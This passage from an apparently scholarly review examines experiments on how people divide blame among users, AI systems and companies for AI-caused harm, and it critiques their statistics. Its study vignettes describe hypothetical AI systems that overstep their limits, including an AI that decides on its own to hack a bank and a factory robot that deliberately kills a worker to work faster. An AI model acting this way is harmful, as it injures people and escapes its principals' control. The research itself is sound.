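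In the Study 4 version, Brown starts the AI and then goes grocery shopping, although the developer says it expects users to watch the system continuously. His absence should have increased his blame, so the developer's failure may have lowered it by more than the raw figures show.

The developer received about 80 points of blame in both versions, although participants thought the company that had seen the test results was better able to foresee the harm (81 points) than the one that had not tested properly (62). In terms of the Path Model, ignorance did not excuse the second company, because it had a duty to find out.

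In both versions, though, the developer broke a norm, so the experiment cannot show how people judge a careful developer, or whether Brown benefits from any mention of a company or only from its negligence. A third version could settle this by having the developer test the system to a high standard and find no problems before the system hacks the bank. If the developer still got 80 points, people would seem to blame companies for whatever their systems do. A much lower score would mean that they had been responding to the negligence. This missing version matters most in practice, because developers in real disputes will often say that they did test.

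When Brown ordered the hack, mentioning the developer made participants think the loss was more likely to have occurred without Brown. They rated that likelihood at 59 points, compared with 23 in Study 2. They still gave him 88 points of blame, so people apparently don't excuse someone who sets out to rob a bank just because the robbery might have happened anyway.

Study 5 left out the developer and split the AI into two parts: a large language model that interprets Brown's request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool" with access to the bank's systems that carries them out. When Brown asked only for money, he got 28 points, against 50 in Study 2 and 45 in Study 1. His blame fell more than in Study 4, even though no person or company was added to the story. This casts doubt on the idea that adding a developer lowers the user's blame because the developer is another *human* party. A more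 detailed account of what happened between a request and a harm may be enough to make the requester seem less important.

The blame assigned to the AI's two parts also complicates the idea that blame goes to whoever chooses the means. The language model did the planning, but participants blamed it slightly less than the tool that executed the plan (70 points against 79). The wording may explain this, since the story describes the tool, but not the model, as acting "autonomously". Otherwise, closeness to the harm may affect blame even among parts of the same machine.

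### Manufacturers and executives

Research on vehicles and weapons shows more directly how blame reaches companies. In an early study, *Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility* (2019), McManus and Rutchick asked participants about a "driver" who had bought an autonomous car that then killed someone in a crash where a death was unavoidable. Participants blamed the owner less when the car had full control, unless the owner had programmed it. Someone who sets a car's rules in advance has chosen what it will do, even if they aren't driving at the time.

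*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) gave participants more parties to blame and compared harms by human drivers and soldiers with identical harms by autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers. Participants blamed the human drivers and soldiers more than they blamed people who used an autonomous vehicle or handed their duties to a robot. They shifted blame to the manufacturer and the technology company's executives as the human became less involved in the harm, or when the human did not know about the programming that led to it.

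The pattern appeared both when participants divided a total among the parties and when they rated each party's blame separately, which shows that they did think worse of the companies. The results don't prove that blaming the company more made people blame the human less, since both judgments could follow from the human having less to do with the harm.

In the bank studies, by contrast, participants blamed the developer only 4 points more when the AI chose the hack than when Brown did, and the difference was not significant. But Carro and Lagnado gave the developer a clear failing in both versions, so participants had good reason to blame it whatever Brown did. In cases about vehicles and soldiers, the human's involvement may have more effect on the company's blame because it helps people work out whose decision led to the harm.

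Some of the blame shifted away from the human falls on the AI itself rather than the company. In an experiment by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan, participants usually blamed the robot when they read that it was autonomous and that a human only monitored it, according to NC State's announcement of the results. Answers also depend on which parties the questionnaire lists, because participants can blame executives only if a study includes them as an option.

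A survey on surgical robots, *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, found less agreement. Respondents held the surgeon most responsible when the surgeon controlled the robot, and the manufacturer most responsible when the robot had a technical fault. When the system made more of the decisions, no party was chosen by a clear majority, but the surgeon was still the most common choice despite having only a limited role in the decisions. The paper links this to what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the human nearest to a complex machine takes the blame for its failure, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

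### The manual mode that nobody uses

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more for an AI system's mistake if the human could in theory have taken over, even if the person lacked the time or ability to do so.

In *The Illusion of Control*, the physician Chuck Dinerstein (2024) describes the experiments. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car in 2035, safer than a human driver, that swerves into traffic and badly injures two people. Half read that the car had no manual mode, and the others read that it had one but the owner had chosen the autonomous mode. On seven-point scales, participants rated the owner's moral responsibility, the criticism and punishment the owner deserved, and their own anger. They condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They held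 the manufacturer more liable than the owner in both cases, but less so when the car had a manual mode.

The same pattern appeared when a robot surgeon mistook a healthy artery for a tumour, when an AI radiologist missed an early cancer, and when a stock-picking program put a widow's entire fortune into a company that went bankrupt within hours. In a further experiment, 454 Americans read about a driverless car that injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, they saw the human as more of a cause and could more easily imagine the human preventing the accident. Both judgments were associated with more blame for the human. Participants blamed the human even when they read that the AI was less likely to err than a person.

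This result fits the finding by Beckers and colleagues that people blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. It can also be explained without an illusion of control. In the Norwegian story, the owner of the car with a manual mode chose to let the car drive on that journey, a choice the other owner did not have. Participants may have blamed the owner for that decision and not for failing to grab the wheel. A story in which the car has a manual mode but the owner has never had an opportunity to use it would separate the two explanations.

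A manual override shifts blame from the company towards its customer. In another of the experiments, 97 Americans chose between two self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual override and cost 10 per cent more. Most chose the override, although they had read that the autonomous mode drove better. If people judge real crashes as they judge these stories, buyers are paying extra for a feature that makes others blame them. Manufacturers would then have a reason to offer it even if nobody can use it in time.

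### The employee beside an AI

In their bank-loan studies, Nyilasy and colleagues found an effect they call AI-Induced Human Responsibility. They did not tell participants how much freedom the AI had. Participants divided 100 points of responsibility for the team's mistake between its two members, using either one slider or three sliders that the researchers averaged. The figures below are the points given to the human employee.

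| Study | Whom participants judged | Beside a human colleague | Beside an AI | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, discrimination (302 people) | Themselves | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, falsified finances (602 people in all of Study 2) | An employee | 51.4 | 64.6 | 0.71 |
| 2, wrong file numbers | An employee | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| 3, loans beyond clients' means (296 people) | Themselves | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
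| 4, discrimination (601 people in all of Study 4) | An employee | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
| 4, discrimination | Themselves | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

The effect size *d* expresses each difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The largest gap is probably 13 points, although the paper's overview reports 14. The overview gives 65.6 for the employee who worked beside an AI in the falsification case, but the results section gives 64.6, which fits the reported test statistics better.

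The increase appeared for both serious and minor harm, but it did not always leave the human with most of the responsibility. In Study 1, participants who imagined working with an AI took just under half of the responsibility, while those who imagined working with a human took 41 points. The increase may therefore have occurred because participants were less willing to shift responsibility to an AI than to a human co-worker. That explanation works less well for Study 2, where participants judged somebody else and divided responsibility almost evenly between two humans.

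In Study 2, participants also rated which member of the team had more autonomy. The employee scored about 70 out of 100 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with another human. A statistical mediation analysis attributed 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility, or 44 per cent, to this difference in perceived autonomy, leaving more than half of the effect unexplained. Study 3 tested whether working with AI threatens people's sense of their own worth and found no sign that this explained the effect. Study 4 tested whether participants were responding to the AI's lack of a mind. They thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not account for the extra responsibility either.

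The contrast between autonomy and mind is weaker than it looks. Participants rated autonomy on sliders that ran from one team member to the other, almost the same format as the responsibility sliders. They rated mind on a seven-point scale, and only for the colleague or the AI. Questions with the same format tend to produce similar answers, which favored a link between autonomy and responsibility. The researchers also did not vary autonomy themselves, so people who had already decided to hold the employee responsible may have rated the employee as more autonomous to match.

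### Reconciling the two patterns

Blame moves towards the AI in the bank-hacking studies and towards the human in the loan studies, but these results may both arise because people blame whoever they think made the decision. Carro and Lagnado told participants outright that the AI had chosen the crime. Nyilasy and colleagues did not say how much freedom the AI had, and participants assumed that it had less than the employee. If so, people should blame an AI heavily when the story says that it decided, and shift blame towards the human when the story does not say who decided.

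A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that participants in Study 2 of the bank hack had divided 100 per cent of the blame between Brown and the AI in proportion to their ratings:

Brown's share when he chose the hack = 87 / (87 + 47) = 65 per cent

Brown's share when the AI chose it = 50 / (50 + 74) = 40 per cent

In the loan studies, the employee working alongside an AI received between 48 and 65 per cent of the blame, which lies within that range. When the division of labour is unclear, the human's share should fall somewhere between the shares for a clear human decision and a clear AI decision. The comparison is only approximate, because the stories and questions differ and people may not split blame in proportion to separate ratings, but the two sets of numbers do not conflict.

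The manual-mode results fit the same account if people see a human who can override the system as having a decision to make. They also suggest why the effect in the loan studies could persist as AI systems gain freedom in practice. A bank can let a system decide nearly every case and still require an employee to approve the outcome. Observers who know only that an employee was on the team, or could object, may assume the employee had much more control than was really the case.

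The loan studies can't show how much responsibility people would assign to the developer, because participants could divide it between only two parties. Someone who mainly blamed the bank, or the firm that built the AI, had no way to say so. When McManus and colleagues offered those options, participants used them. In the bank hack, when the AI had chosen the crime, participants blamed the negligent developer more than either Brown or the AI. An employee who gets 65 per cent of the responsibility on a two-way slider might therefore get much less if participants could also assign it to companies.

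Nyilasy and colleagues propose testing whether their effect reverses when the AI has broad authority or when rules tightly constrain the human. Their loan case would suit this test if participants rated blame separately for the employee, the AI, the bank and the developer. If people blame whoever makes the decision, they should blame the employee less and the AI more when the AI approves loans alone. If people instead hold humans responsible by default, blame for the employee should stay high even when the employee had no say.

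## How seeing a mind in the AI changes its blame and the company's

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center offered early COVID-19 vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, although residents were working on the front lines. The priority list did include some administrators and remote workers. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed the mistake on "very complex algorithms", and some of the residents who protested chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, warns that organisations could use AI as a scapegoat in this way, especially if people come to see it as having a mind.

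Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, argues that anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to things that lack them, distorts judgments of responsibility. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that it could shift responsibility away from the organisations that design, deploy and govern AI systems. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes the same point about policy language. These arguments combine more blame for the AI with less blame for the company, but people who blame the AI more don't necessarily blame the company less.

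### Agency and experience

Following a survey by Gray and colleagues (2007), psychologists usually describe perceived mind along two dimensions, agency (thinking, planning and acting intentionally) and experience (having feelings such as pain, fear or joy). People see a lot of both in an adult, a lot of experience but little agency in a baby, and some agency but almost no experience in a robot.

Agency matters in the Path Model because something that can plan can also act intentionally and for reasons, and it might have been able to prevent the harm. When Gray and colleagues asked people which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death, people tended to choose the one with more agency.

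The argument that perceived experience increases blame is less direct. An AI system that feels nothing may be unable to understand what a harm is like for the victim, so people may doubt that it grasps the norm it broke. Blame and punishment also seem pointless if their target can't feel pain or shame. Perceived feelings can also suggest a motive, as when a robot that hurts a colleague seems to resent her. But people who think an AI system can suffer might pity it and blame it less.

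People see more mind in some AI systems than in others. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) compares 26 AI systems and other entities and reports that people attribute surprisingly high moral agency (the capacity to do right or wrong) to some AI systems.

### Joo's survey of real incidents

In Joo's first study, 180 participants each read three of five stories based on real incidents. One was modelled on the Stanford vaccine list. In the others, an AI system showed violent videos to children, labelled photos of African Americans as gorillas, displayed discriminatory attitudes towards people with disabilities, or censored important news. Participants rated the AI from 1 to 7 on agency (being aware of its surroundings, planning and making intentional decisions) and experience (feeling emotions and having a personality). They then divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among four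 parties.

The table shows the average shares of blame and their correlations with perceived mind. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative correlation means that people who scored higher on one measure tended to score lower on the other.

| Party | Average share (per cent) | Correlation with perceived agency | Correlation with perceived experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.8 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
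| Programmer | 40.5 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Company | 34.8 | −0.19 | −0.23 |
| Government | 16.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share of the blame and the company a smaller one. In a regression that accounted for differences between participants and between stories, each extra point of perceived mind was associated with 3.8 more percentage points of blame for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company. The programmer's and government's shares did not fall reliably.

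When Joo separated perceived experience from perceived agency, each point of experience went with 4.1 more points of blame for the AI, and each point of agency with only 1.0. For the company, Joo's text mistakenly repeats the AI's positive coefficient for experience (4.09), but the negative correlation in the table shows that the company's share of blame fell as perceived experience rose.

Most participants saw little mind in these systems, with average ratings of 2.5 out of 7 for agency and 1.6 for experience. Joo collected the data in January and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and people who have since spent years talking to chatbots may give higher ratings. The study also can't show whether seeing a mind causes blame or the reverse.

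### Giving the AI a hobby

Joo's next two studies were experiments. In Study 2, participants read about the vaccine list, the censored news, or both. The humanlike version of the vaccine story calls the AI Tay and describes it as "a tall 30-year-old male" who likes coffee, has a dog and whose favourite film is *Star Wars*. The plain version leaves out these details. Participants gave each party a separate rating for fault, from 1 to 7. Because of a technical problem, many read only one story, so 163 people gave 216 sets of answers.

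Study 3 gave 101 participants one story, in which an AI system shows violent cartoons to a three-year-old. Joo wanted to rule out the possibility that people had noticed the AI only because the earlier stories mentioned nobody else. The new story described a programmer who developed the AI, a company that planned and funded it while complying with government policies, and a management team that made final decisions with the algorithm. Participants again divided 100 per cent of the responsibility.

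| Party | Study 2 rating, plain AI | Study 2 rating, humanlike AI | Study 3 share, plain AI | Study 3 share, humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| Management team | not rated | not rated | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2 | 11.1 |

Participants in both experiments blamed the AI more when it was described as humanlike. In Study 2, the description did not change how much they liked or trusted the AI or felt threatened by it, so a general change of attitude is less likely to explain the result.

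In Study 2, the company's blame rose by about 0.4 points, though the rise was not quite significant (p = 0.08). The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83. The study therefore provides evidence against blame displacement, because its results are hard to reconcile with any fall in the company's blame large enough to matter.

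Joo suggests that separate scales may have made it hard for participants to tell the parties' roles apart, but participants still rated the AI about three points below every other party. They may instead have thought worse of the organisation for letting a program described as having a favourite film make a decision about vaccines. The wording also differed between studies, as participants rated fault in Study 2 and responsibility in the other two.

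In Study 3 the company's share of the blame did fall, but the evidence is weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction and so reach significance more easily. The p-values were 0.04 for the rise in the AI's share and 0.045 for the fall in the company's. The usual two-tailed tests would double them to about 0.08 and 0.09, both above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

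A one-tailed test is easier to defend for the AI than for the other parties, because Joo had predicted that the AI's blame would rise. Joo also predicted that another party's blame would fall, without specifying whose. The first study suggested it would be the company's, but Joo tested four parties in Study 3, and each extra test makes a chance result more likely.

The humanlike version of Study 3 described the AI, Tony, as "a fun-loving guy" who plays guitar, but it also said he "can make intentional decisions". Participants may have responded to Tony's personality or to the suggestion that he had decided for himself. If they responded to that suggestion, the experiment partly repeats the findings on perceived autonomy.

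### What a fixed total does to the answers

When shares of blame must add up to 100, a larger share for the AI leaves less for everyone else. Joo's first study contains enough information to calculate how much of the drop in the company's share this rule explains, although Joo does not do so.

The calculation uses two measures. Variance shows how widely a share differs between participants and equals the standard deviation squared. Covariance shows how two shares move together, and is negative if one tends to be low when the other is high. Call the four shares A for the AI, P for the programmer, C for the company and G for the government. For every participant:

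A + P + C + G = 100

Because 100 never varies, the AI's share cannot covary with the total:

Cov(A, A + P + C + G) = 0

The covariance of A with itself is its variance, so this becomes:

Cov(A, P) + Cov(A, C) + Cov(A, G) = −Var(A)

The covariances between the AI's share of blame and the other parties' shares must therefore add up to the negative of the variance of the AI's share, whatever participants think. The AI's share had a standard deviation of 10.15, so its variance was about 103. Each covariance is the correlation between two shares multiplied by both their standard deviations.

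| Party | Calculation | Covariance with the AI's share | Part of the offset (per cent) | Part of all responsibility not given to the AI (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | −0.44 × 10.15 × 14.30 | −63.9 | 61.8 | 37.8 |
| Programmer | −0.11 × 10.15 × 16.39 | −18.3 | 17.7 | 43.9 |
| Government | −0.15 × 10.15 × 13.95 | −21.2 | 20.5 | 18.3 |

The covariances add up to −103.4, which matches the AI's variance in size, apart from rounding. Participants could not have avoided this offset, so it is not in itself evidence of blame displacement.

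Participants could choose whose share to reduce, though, and most of the reduction came from the company's. On average, a participant who gave the AI 10 more points of blame than another participant did gave the company about 6.2 fewer and the programmer about 2 fewer. If everyone had reduced the other shares in proportion, the company would have received about 3.8 fewer points and the programmer more than 4 fewer.

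Each extra point of perceived mind went with 3.8 more points of blame for the AI. By the same comparison, proportional shrinking would have lowered the company's blame by 1.4 points. Joo estimated that it fell by 2.95, with a confidence interval from 1.58 to 4.34. The company's blame therefore fell somewhat more than proportional shrinking would explain, although the low end of the interval is only slightly above 1.4 and this check ignores the uncertainty in the AI's figure.

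The extra loss could be blame displacement, or it could reflect differences in how people explain failures. Someone who sees the gorilla label as a technical fault will tend to blame the software and its programmer, while someone who sees it as a result of careless management will blame the company. These differences would make the AI's share rise as the company's fell, without either judgment causing the other. They would also explain why the programmer's share did not fall. The standard deviation of the AI's share was larger than its average, so a fairly small number of participants who blamed the AI heavily may have had a large effect on the result.

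In Study 3, the rest of the responsibility again did not shrink in proportion. The AI gained 4.4 points, of which the company's proportional part would have been:

4.4 × 29.5 / (100 − 5.8) = 1.4 points

The company actually lost 6.3 points, more than the AI gained, while the programmer gained 2.8. Arithmetic leaves 4.9 points of the company's loss unexplained, but the standard error of the company's change was about 3.6 points, so chance could easily have produced the unexplained part.

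Turning Study 2's ratings into shares shows the opposite problem. A rating of 1 meant "not at all", so the calculation first subtracts 1 from each rating:

company's share with the plain AI = 4.63 / (1.36 + 4.78 + 4.63 + 4.02) = 31.3 per cent

company's share with the humanlike AI = 5.04 / (2.03 + 5.13 + 5.04 + 4.23) = 30.7 per cent

The company's share drops slightly although participants rated it more at fault.

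### A strong correlation between blame for the AI and the company

The largest figure in favour of blame displacement is a correlation of −0.68, from the second study in *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility* (Mello and colleagues, 2026). Participants who held the AI more responsible tended to hold the company that created it less responsible. The 430 participants read six descriptions of a home assistant that did good and bad things, then rated the responsibility of several parties. The researchers varied whether the assistant was highly, slightly or not at all humanlike, and participants blamed it more when it was more humanlike.

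Mello and colleagues call this strong evidence of displacement, but its strength depends on a detail that they leave out of their abstract: whether each participant's ratings had to add up to a fixed total. Suppose that participants divided 100 points among the AI, the company and one other party, and that the AI's and company's shares varied equally. The other party's share is then 100 − A − C, and its variance fixes the correlation between the AI and the company:

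r = k² / 2 − 1

Here *k* is the standard deviation of the third party's share divided by that of the AI's. If all three shares vary equally, *k* is 1 and the correlation is −0.5. If the third party's share varies 80 per cent as much as the others, the correlation is −0.68. The reported figure could therefore arise because the shares must add up to a fixed total, even if nobody thought better of the company.

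If participants rated each party separately, a correlation of −0.68 between blame for the AI and blame for the company would be remarkable. People who rate one party harshly often rate the others harshly too, which pushes correlations upwards. A strongly negative correlation would mean that most participants saw more blame for one as a reason to give less to the other.

Even then, the correlation would not show that humanlike design protects the company. It compares people who hold the AI more or less responsible, and doesn't test whether making the assistant more humanlike lowers the company's rating. The abstract reports no such effect. It does report that a more humanlike assistant received more blame, which, together with the correlation, makes it plausible that humanlike design shifts blame away from the company. But a humanlike description might increase blame for the AI without reducing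 blame for the company, even if people who already blame the AI more tend to blame the company less.

Mello and colleagues also conclude that companies have a perverse incentive to make AI humanlike, because this increases trust and deflects blame. In their first study, 309 participants talked to a chatbot that used either more or less humanlike language, and they trusted the more humanlike version more on every measure. That result may not hold everywhere. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that designers can reliably make people anthropomorphise an AI system, but the effects on engagement and trust vary much more than theorists had assumed.

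### A robot that means to do harm

A machine can also seem to have a mind because it appears to act on purpose. Three experiments, with a total of 613 American participants, used a fictional factory robot called George and a maintenance worker called Lucy. In the first, George kills Lucy by crushing her head. In one version he does it intentionally because he has learned that he works faster without her, and in another he malfunctions and fails to recognise her. Participants rated separately how much blame, condemnation and punishment the robot, the company and the developers each deserved.

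Participants blamed the robot, George, more when it acted on purpose, by 0.65 standard deviations. They blamed the company and the developers about equally in both versions, and in each version they blamed them more than the robot. Blame for the robot did not correlate with blame for the company or the developers.

In the second experiment, the injury was reduced to a cut finger, and this time participants blamed all three parties more when George had acted on purpose. In the third, the victim was the company, which lost orders and profit, and people who blamed the robot more also tended to blame the company and developers more. Separate ratings showed no trade-off in any of the three experiments, and the correlations were far from the −0.68 that Mello and colleagues found.

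The Path Model can explain why the company's blame rose after a minor injury. A robot that has learned to attack people reflects much worse on its makers than one that breaks down, because it suggests that they built something dangerous or failed to monitor what it learned. Seeing intent in a machine can therefore increase blame for the people responsible for it. The company's blame did not rise in this way after Lucy's death, perhaps only because participants already blamed it heavily for a fatal accident.

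In the first two experiments, participants also attributed more agency and experience to a robot that acted on purpose. Only the difference in experience statistically explained some of the extra blame. The fatal version may have hinted at experience by saying that nobody knew whether George felt remorse, but the difference in perceived experience was about the same in the cut-finger version, which left this out.

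Perceived feelings mattered more than perceived planning, which is odd because intention is part of agency. One explanation is that most people already grant a sophisticated machine some agency. Participants rated George about 5 out of 7 for agency even when he malfunctioned, and about 2 for experience. A high agency rating may therefore mean that someone thinks the robot is clever, while a high experience rating identifies the smaller group who are willing to treat it somewhat like a person. Experience was also the better predictor in Joo's first study, which fits this explanation.

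### When nobody knows who failed

George obviously caused Lucy's injuries, but in many real failures the cause is unclear. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), Kawai, Miyake and colleagues created such a case with a money game. In each of ten rounds, two players choose either to ask for more or to give way. If only one asks for more, that player earns 100 yen and the other earns 20. If both ask, each loses 10 yen, and if neither does, nobody earns anything.

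The 48 participants, all Japanese and in their twenties, played once with a woman, once with a small robot and once with a computer. Each partner asked for more six times and gave way four times in a random order, whatever the participant did. The researchers told participants, falsely, that earlier players had averaged 500 yen. Everyone fell short of this, then rated how much they and their partner had each caused the poor result and were responsible for it.

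Participants who saw more experience in the robot held it more responsible relative to themselves (a correlation of 0.34). But those who saw more agency in it held it less responsible (−0.43) and considered it less of a cause (−0.40). Kawai and colleagues suggest that when people don't know who failed, they are less likely to suspect a robot they consider intelligent. They may think that a machine capable of planning probably played well, and conclude that they played badly.

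Agency may therefore have opposite effects at different steps of the Path Model. It may make people more likely to blame an agent once they know that it caused the harm, but less likely to suspect it while they are still looking for the cause. In the nH Predict case, a reviewer who sees the software as highly intelligent might at first doubt that its forecast was wrong.

The study is too small to support this firmly. Kawai and colleagues subtracted participants' ratings of themselves from their ratings of the robot, so the negative correlation with agency could mean that participants blamed themselves more, rather than that they blamed the robot less. Only a few hundred yen were at stake, and there was no company to blame. The computer's correlations with responsibility were not significant, but they were in the same direction as the robot's (0.28 for experience and −0.23 for agency). With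 48 participants, the differences between the robot and the computer could easily be due to chance.

Humanlike design may also discourage people from looking for the cause of an error. Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Normality*, argue that minor errors by a humanlike chatbot seem normal because people expect humans to err, so users make less effort to find the cause and react less negatively. Two experiments generally supported this theory. Joo's stories are a poor guide to minor errors, because few people would regard a racist label or a violent children's video as minor. People might therefore blame a humanlike chatbot less than a less humanlike one for getting an appointment time wrong, but more for insulting a patient.

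### Blaming the AI for one's own wrongs

Most of these experiments used participants who had no part in the harm and nothing to gain from blaming the AI, whereas the Stanford executives had a good deal to gain. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) examined self-interest in three preregistered studies with 1,259 participants. Each situation involved both a human and an AI system in a moral transgression. People attributed moral responsibility to the AI when the transgression was their own, but not when it was somebody else's.

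Alicke's culpable control model would predict this, since people who want to avoid blame have a reason to interpret the evidence in their own favour. To make the AI a better culprit, someone looking for an excuse may decide that it understood what it was doing. Seeing a mind in the AI would then be partly a result of blaming it, and a correlation between the two could not show which came first. Joo's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided who read the humanlike description.

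The question format may also matter here. Joo notes that Dong and Bocian's results differed between questions that had people divide a fixed amount of blame and questions that used ordinary rating scales.

The fourth bank-loan study offers a rough check on whether people treat AI as a special scapegoat. Participants who imagined being the employee gave themselves less responsibility than other participants gave the employee, by 8.5 points when the teammate was an AI system and 9.8 points when the teammate was human. People were about as willing to excuse themselves at the expense of a human colleague as at the expense of an AI system.

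An organisation may still find it more convenient to blame an AI system, because the system can't dispute the organisation's account of what happened. None of these studies surveyed executives about how they would explain a real failure, or tested whether the public believes executives who blame the software.

### More blame for the AI, but not clearly less for the company

The experiments differ in the stories they used, but sorting them by question format reveals a pattern.

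| Study | Format | Blame for the AI | Blame for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joo, Study 1 | Shares of 100 | Higher among people who saw more mind | Lower among the same people |
| Joo, Study 3 | Shares of 100 | 4.4 points higher for a humanlike AI | 6.3 points lower |
| Mello and colleagues, Study 2 | Not stated in the abstract | Higher for a humanlike AI | Lower among people who held the AI more responsible |
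| Joo, Study 2 | Separate ratings | 0.67 points higher for a humanlike AI | 0.41 points higher, not significant |
| Factory robot, death | Separate ratings | Higher when it acted on purpose | No significant change |
| Factory robot, cut finger | Separate ratings | Higher when it acted on purpose | Higher |

There is fairly good evidence that people blame an AI system more when they see a mind in it, because the effect appears in both formats and with several ways of making the system seem to have a mind. The effect is usually modest, though. Even Tony, the guitar-playing AI, received only a tenth of the responsibility, the smallest share of any party.

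There are exceptions. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* compared a humanised and a mechanical description of an AI adviser whose wrong medical advice cost a user money. The description alone had no significant effect. In the bank-loan studies, perceived mind did not explain why people held the employee more responsible. Among mock jurors, perceived mind is only weakly linked to the fault they assign to an AI system.

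Whether seeing a mind in the AI reduces the company's blame depends on how blame is measured. The company's blame clearly fell only where participants had to divide a fixed total, or may have had to. Joo's first study suggests that the company's share fell more than proportionally, so some blame may really have shifted away from it. But when participants rated each party separately, the company's blame stayed about the same or rose. Writers who warn that humanlike AI helps companies escape blame are therefore relying on an effect with weaker support than the increase in the AI's own blame.

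An experiment could test the claim directly by describing the same harmful AI system in plain or humanlike terms and randomly assigning participants either to divide 100 points of blame among the parties or to rate each party separately. If blame moved away from the company, its separate rating would fall, not only its share of the points. In Joo's second study, the company's rating had a standard error of 0.22 points with 163 participants. This suggests that detecting a fall of 0.2 points with 80 per cent power would require a standard error of about 0.07, which would take around 1,600 people with the same design.

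## How the visibility of the company changes its blame

In the experiments on perceived mind, researchers varied how they described the AI, but an account of a harm can also show more or less of the company behind it. This corporate visibility depends on whether the account names the company, whether it describes the company's decisions, and whether an outsider can tell from the company's structure who acted.

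The nH Predict case shows the difference between naming a company and describing its decision. A headline reading "Algorithm ends patient's nursing care" leaves the company out, while "UnitedHealthcare ends patient's nursing care" names it as the one that acted. Neither headline describes a decision. An article reporting the alleged instruction to keep stays close to the algorithm's forecast would describe one. Even then, readers who don't know how naviHealth, UnitedHealthcare and UnitedHealth Group are related could struggle to tell whose managers gave the instruction.

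In the Path Model, people look for the agent who caused the harm, and naming the company gives them another candidate. If a company's decision is described, people can judge it at the later steps. A confusing corporate structure can stop them from connecting the decision with the company that made it.

### The AI as the subject of the sentence

Grammar can affect how much people blame a human. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky (2011), people read about a Mrs Smith who reaches for a napkin, and a tablecloth catches fire. They blamed her more, and held her more liable for the cost, when they read "she toppled the candle" rather than "the candle toppled". Other researchers have since replicated the experiment.

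*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tested for a similar effect with AI. In its story, a company called Health A.I. releases "Dr. A.I.", a language model that gives medical advice. The model suggests a dangerous home cure for the common cold, several people end up in hospital and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the company is described as creating the model, and the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The final sample was 122 students at the University of South Carolina, who rated each party's responsibility on a separate scale from 1 to 100.

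Petersen and Almor conclude that people hold the company less responsible when the AI is the grammatical agent, but the average ratings do not show this.

| Party | AI as agent (57 people) | AI as instrument (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The company's average was almost 3 points higher when the AI was the agent. The standard deviations imply a standard error of about 4.1 points for that difference, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 11. A study of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Petersen and Almor warn that averages summarize these data poorly because many participants chose exactly 50 or 100 for the company, but the medians were also close, at 72 and 71.

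Petersen and Almor base their conclusion on a statistical model that includes participants' self-reported experience with AI. In that model, the effect of wording on the company's rating is negative (z = −2.01), while the interaction between wording and experience is positive (z = 2.42), so the effect found among people with little experience weakens, and eventually reverses, as experience grows. This contradicts their report that wording lowered the company's rating for everyone, and did so more strongly among experienced participants.

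Their model of the AI's rating helps to explain the discrepancy. Its coefficients have the same pattern of signs (−1.86 and 2.13), and they report that inexperienced participants held the AI more responsible when it was the agent. If they coded the two versions the same way in both models, inexperienced participants also held the company more responsible in that version, and only the more experienced held it less responsible. This would account for the raw averages, because most of the students had little experience (half rated theirs at 10 or below). The study is therefore weak evidence that agentive wording protects companies, and it may even suggest the opposite for beginners.

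Both versions of the story name Health A.I. and end with families preparing to sue it, so the experiment tests the effect of grammar, not of naming the company. Rating scales are a poor way to test naming, because asking how responsible the company is reminds every participant that there is one. Researchers could avoid this by asking "Who is to blame?" before listing any parties, then comparing how many people mention the company when the story names it and when it doesn't.

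### General reading about AI

Critics of humanlike language, including Brookings in its piece on policy terms, worry more about how people talk about AI in general than about any one story. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science. Of these, 718 took part in the comparison of wording. They read seven or eight pages drawn from three real articles, either about large language models or about recommendation systems such as Netflix's and Amazon's.

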